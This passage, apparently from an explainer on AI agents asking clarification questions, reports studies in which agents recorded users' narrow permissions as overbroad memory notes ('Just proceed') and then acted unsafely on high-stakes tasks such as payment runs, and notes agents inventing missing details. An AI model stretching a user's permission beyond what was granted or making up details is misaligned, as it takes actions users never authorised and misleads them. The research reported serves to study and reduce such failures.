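An answer may not give the agent all the information it needs. In *DelegationBench*, researchers replied to agents' questions with a fixed "Yes, go ahead with that action." After simple requests for permission, the agent acted in 117 of 120 cases. After questions about timing, it acted in only a third of cases, because "yes" doesn't answer a question like "Shall I delete these now or on Friday?"

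An agent can also apply an answer much too widely. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save notes about their users between sessions. Each agent was first given a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent finished the job and wrote a note. In a new session, an agent with that note received a simulated high-stakes task, such as a payment run. The agent could discover a problem by checking first or find a reason to ask the user.

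Without the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of cases. With them, the rates were 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the kind of task. One note said that the user didn't want to be asked to confirm actions beforehand and ended with "Just proceed."

If H is the set of situations that the user's words covered and M is the set that the note covers, the note is too broad when M contains situations outside H:

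M ∖ H ≠ ∅

A model rated 599 of the notes and judged 93% of them broader than the instruction. Better notes would not solve the whole problem, because agents given the original conversation instead of a note still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of cases. They were also generalising too widely from an accurate record.

The users in this experiment were telling the agent it didn't need to ask, not answering a clarification question. The researchers also scripted the users' replies and designed the later tasks to expose the problem, so the rates don't predict what happens in ordinary use. Still, the example rule makes such an exchange likely. Someone who has answered ten questions about newsletters may well say "You don't need to ask me about these", and the agent could save that as permission to stop asking about anything.

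An agent should extend a permission more cautiously than a restriction. Extending a permission too far risks L, while extending a restriction too far burdens the user with an unnecessary question (c). With L at 100 and c at 2, the agent should extend a permission to a new kind of message only if there is less than a 2% chance that the user would object. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends keeping the user's limits in place when the plan changes.

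Users can also limit the scope of their answer: "You don't need to ask about newsletters from shops. Keep asking about everything else." They may spot an obvious mistake by reading the agent's saved notes, but Liang and colleagues found that how broad a note looked didn't consistently predict how unsafely the agent behaved.

### Cases that neither side foresees

Clarification questions can miss cases that neither the agent nor the user thinks of. For example, a user might carefully answer every question about email, but if neither of them thinks of calendar invitations, the agent could later send thirty guests an invitation with a private note in the description. Even a question about the right topic may not reveal the missing case if the agent accepts the user's mistaken view of the problem, as some agents did in Ruan and colleagues' coding conversations.

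Questions at the start therefore can't replace questions later, when a new kind of case comes up. But agents may be least likely to ask then. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier research in which ten language models asked too few questions, and the problem worsened as conversations got longer. It also describes a study in which agents tended to make up missing details they needed.
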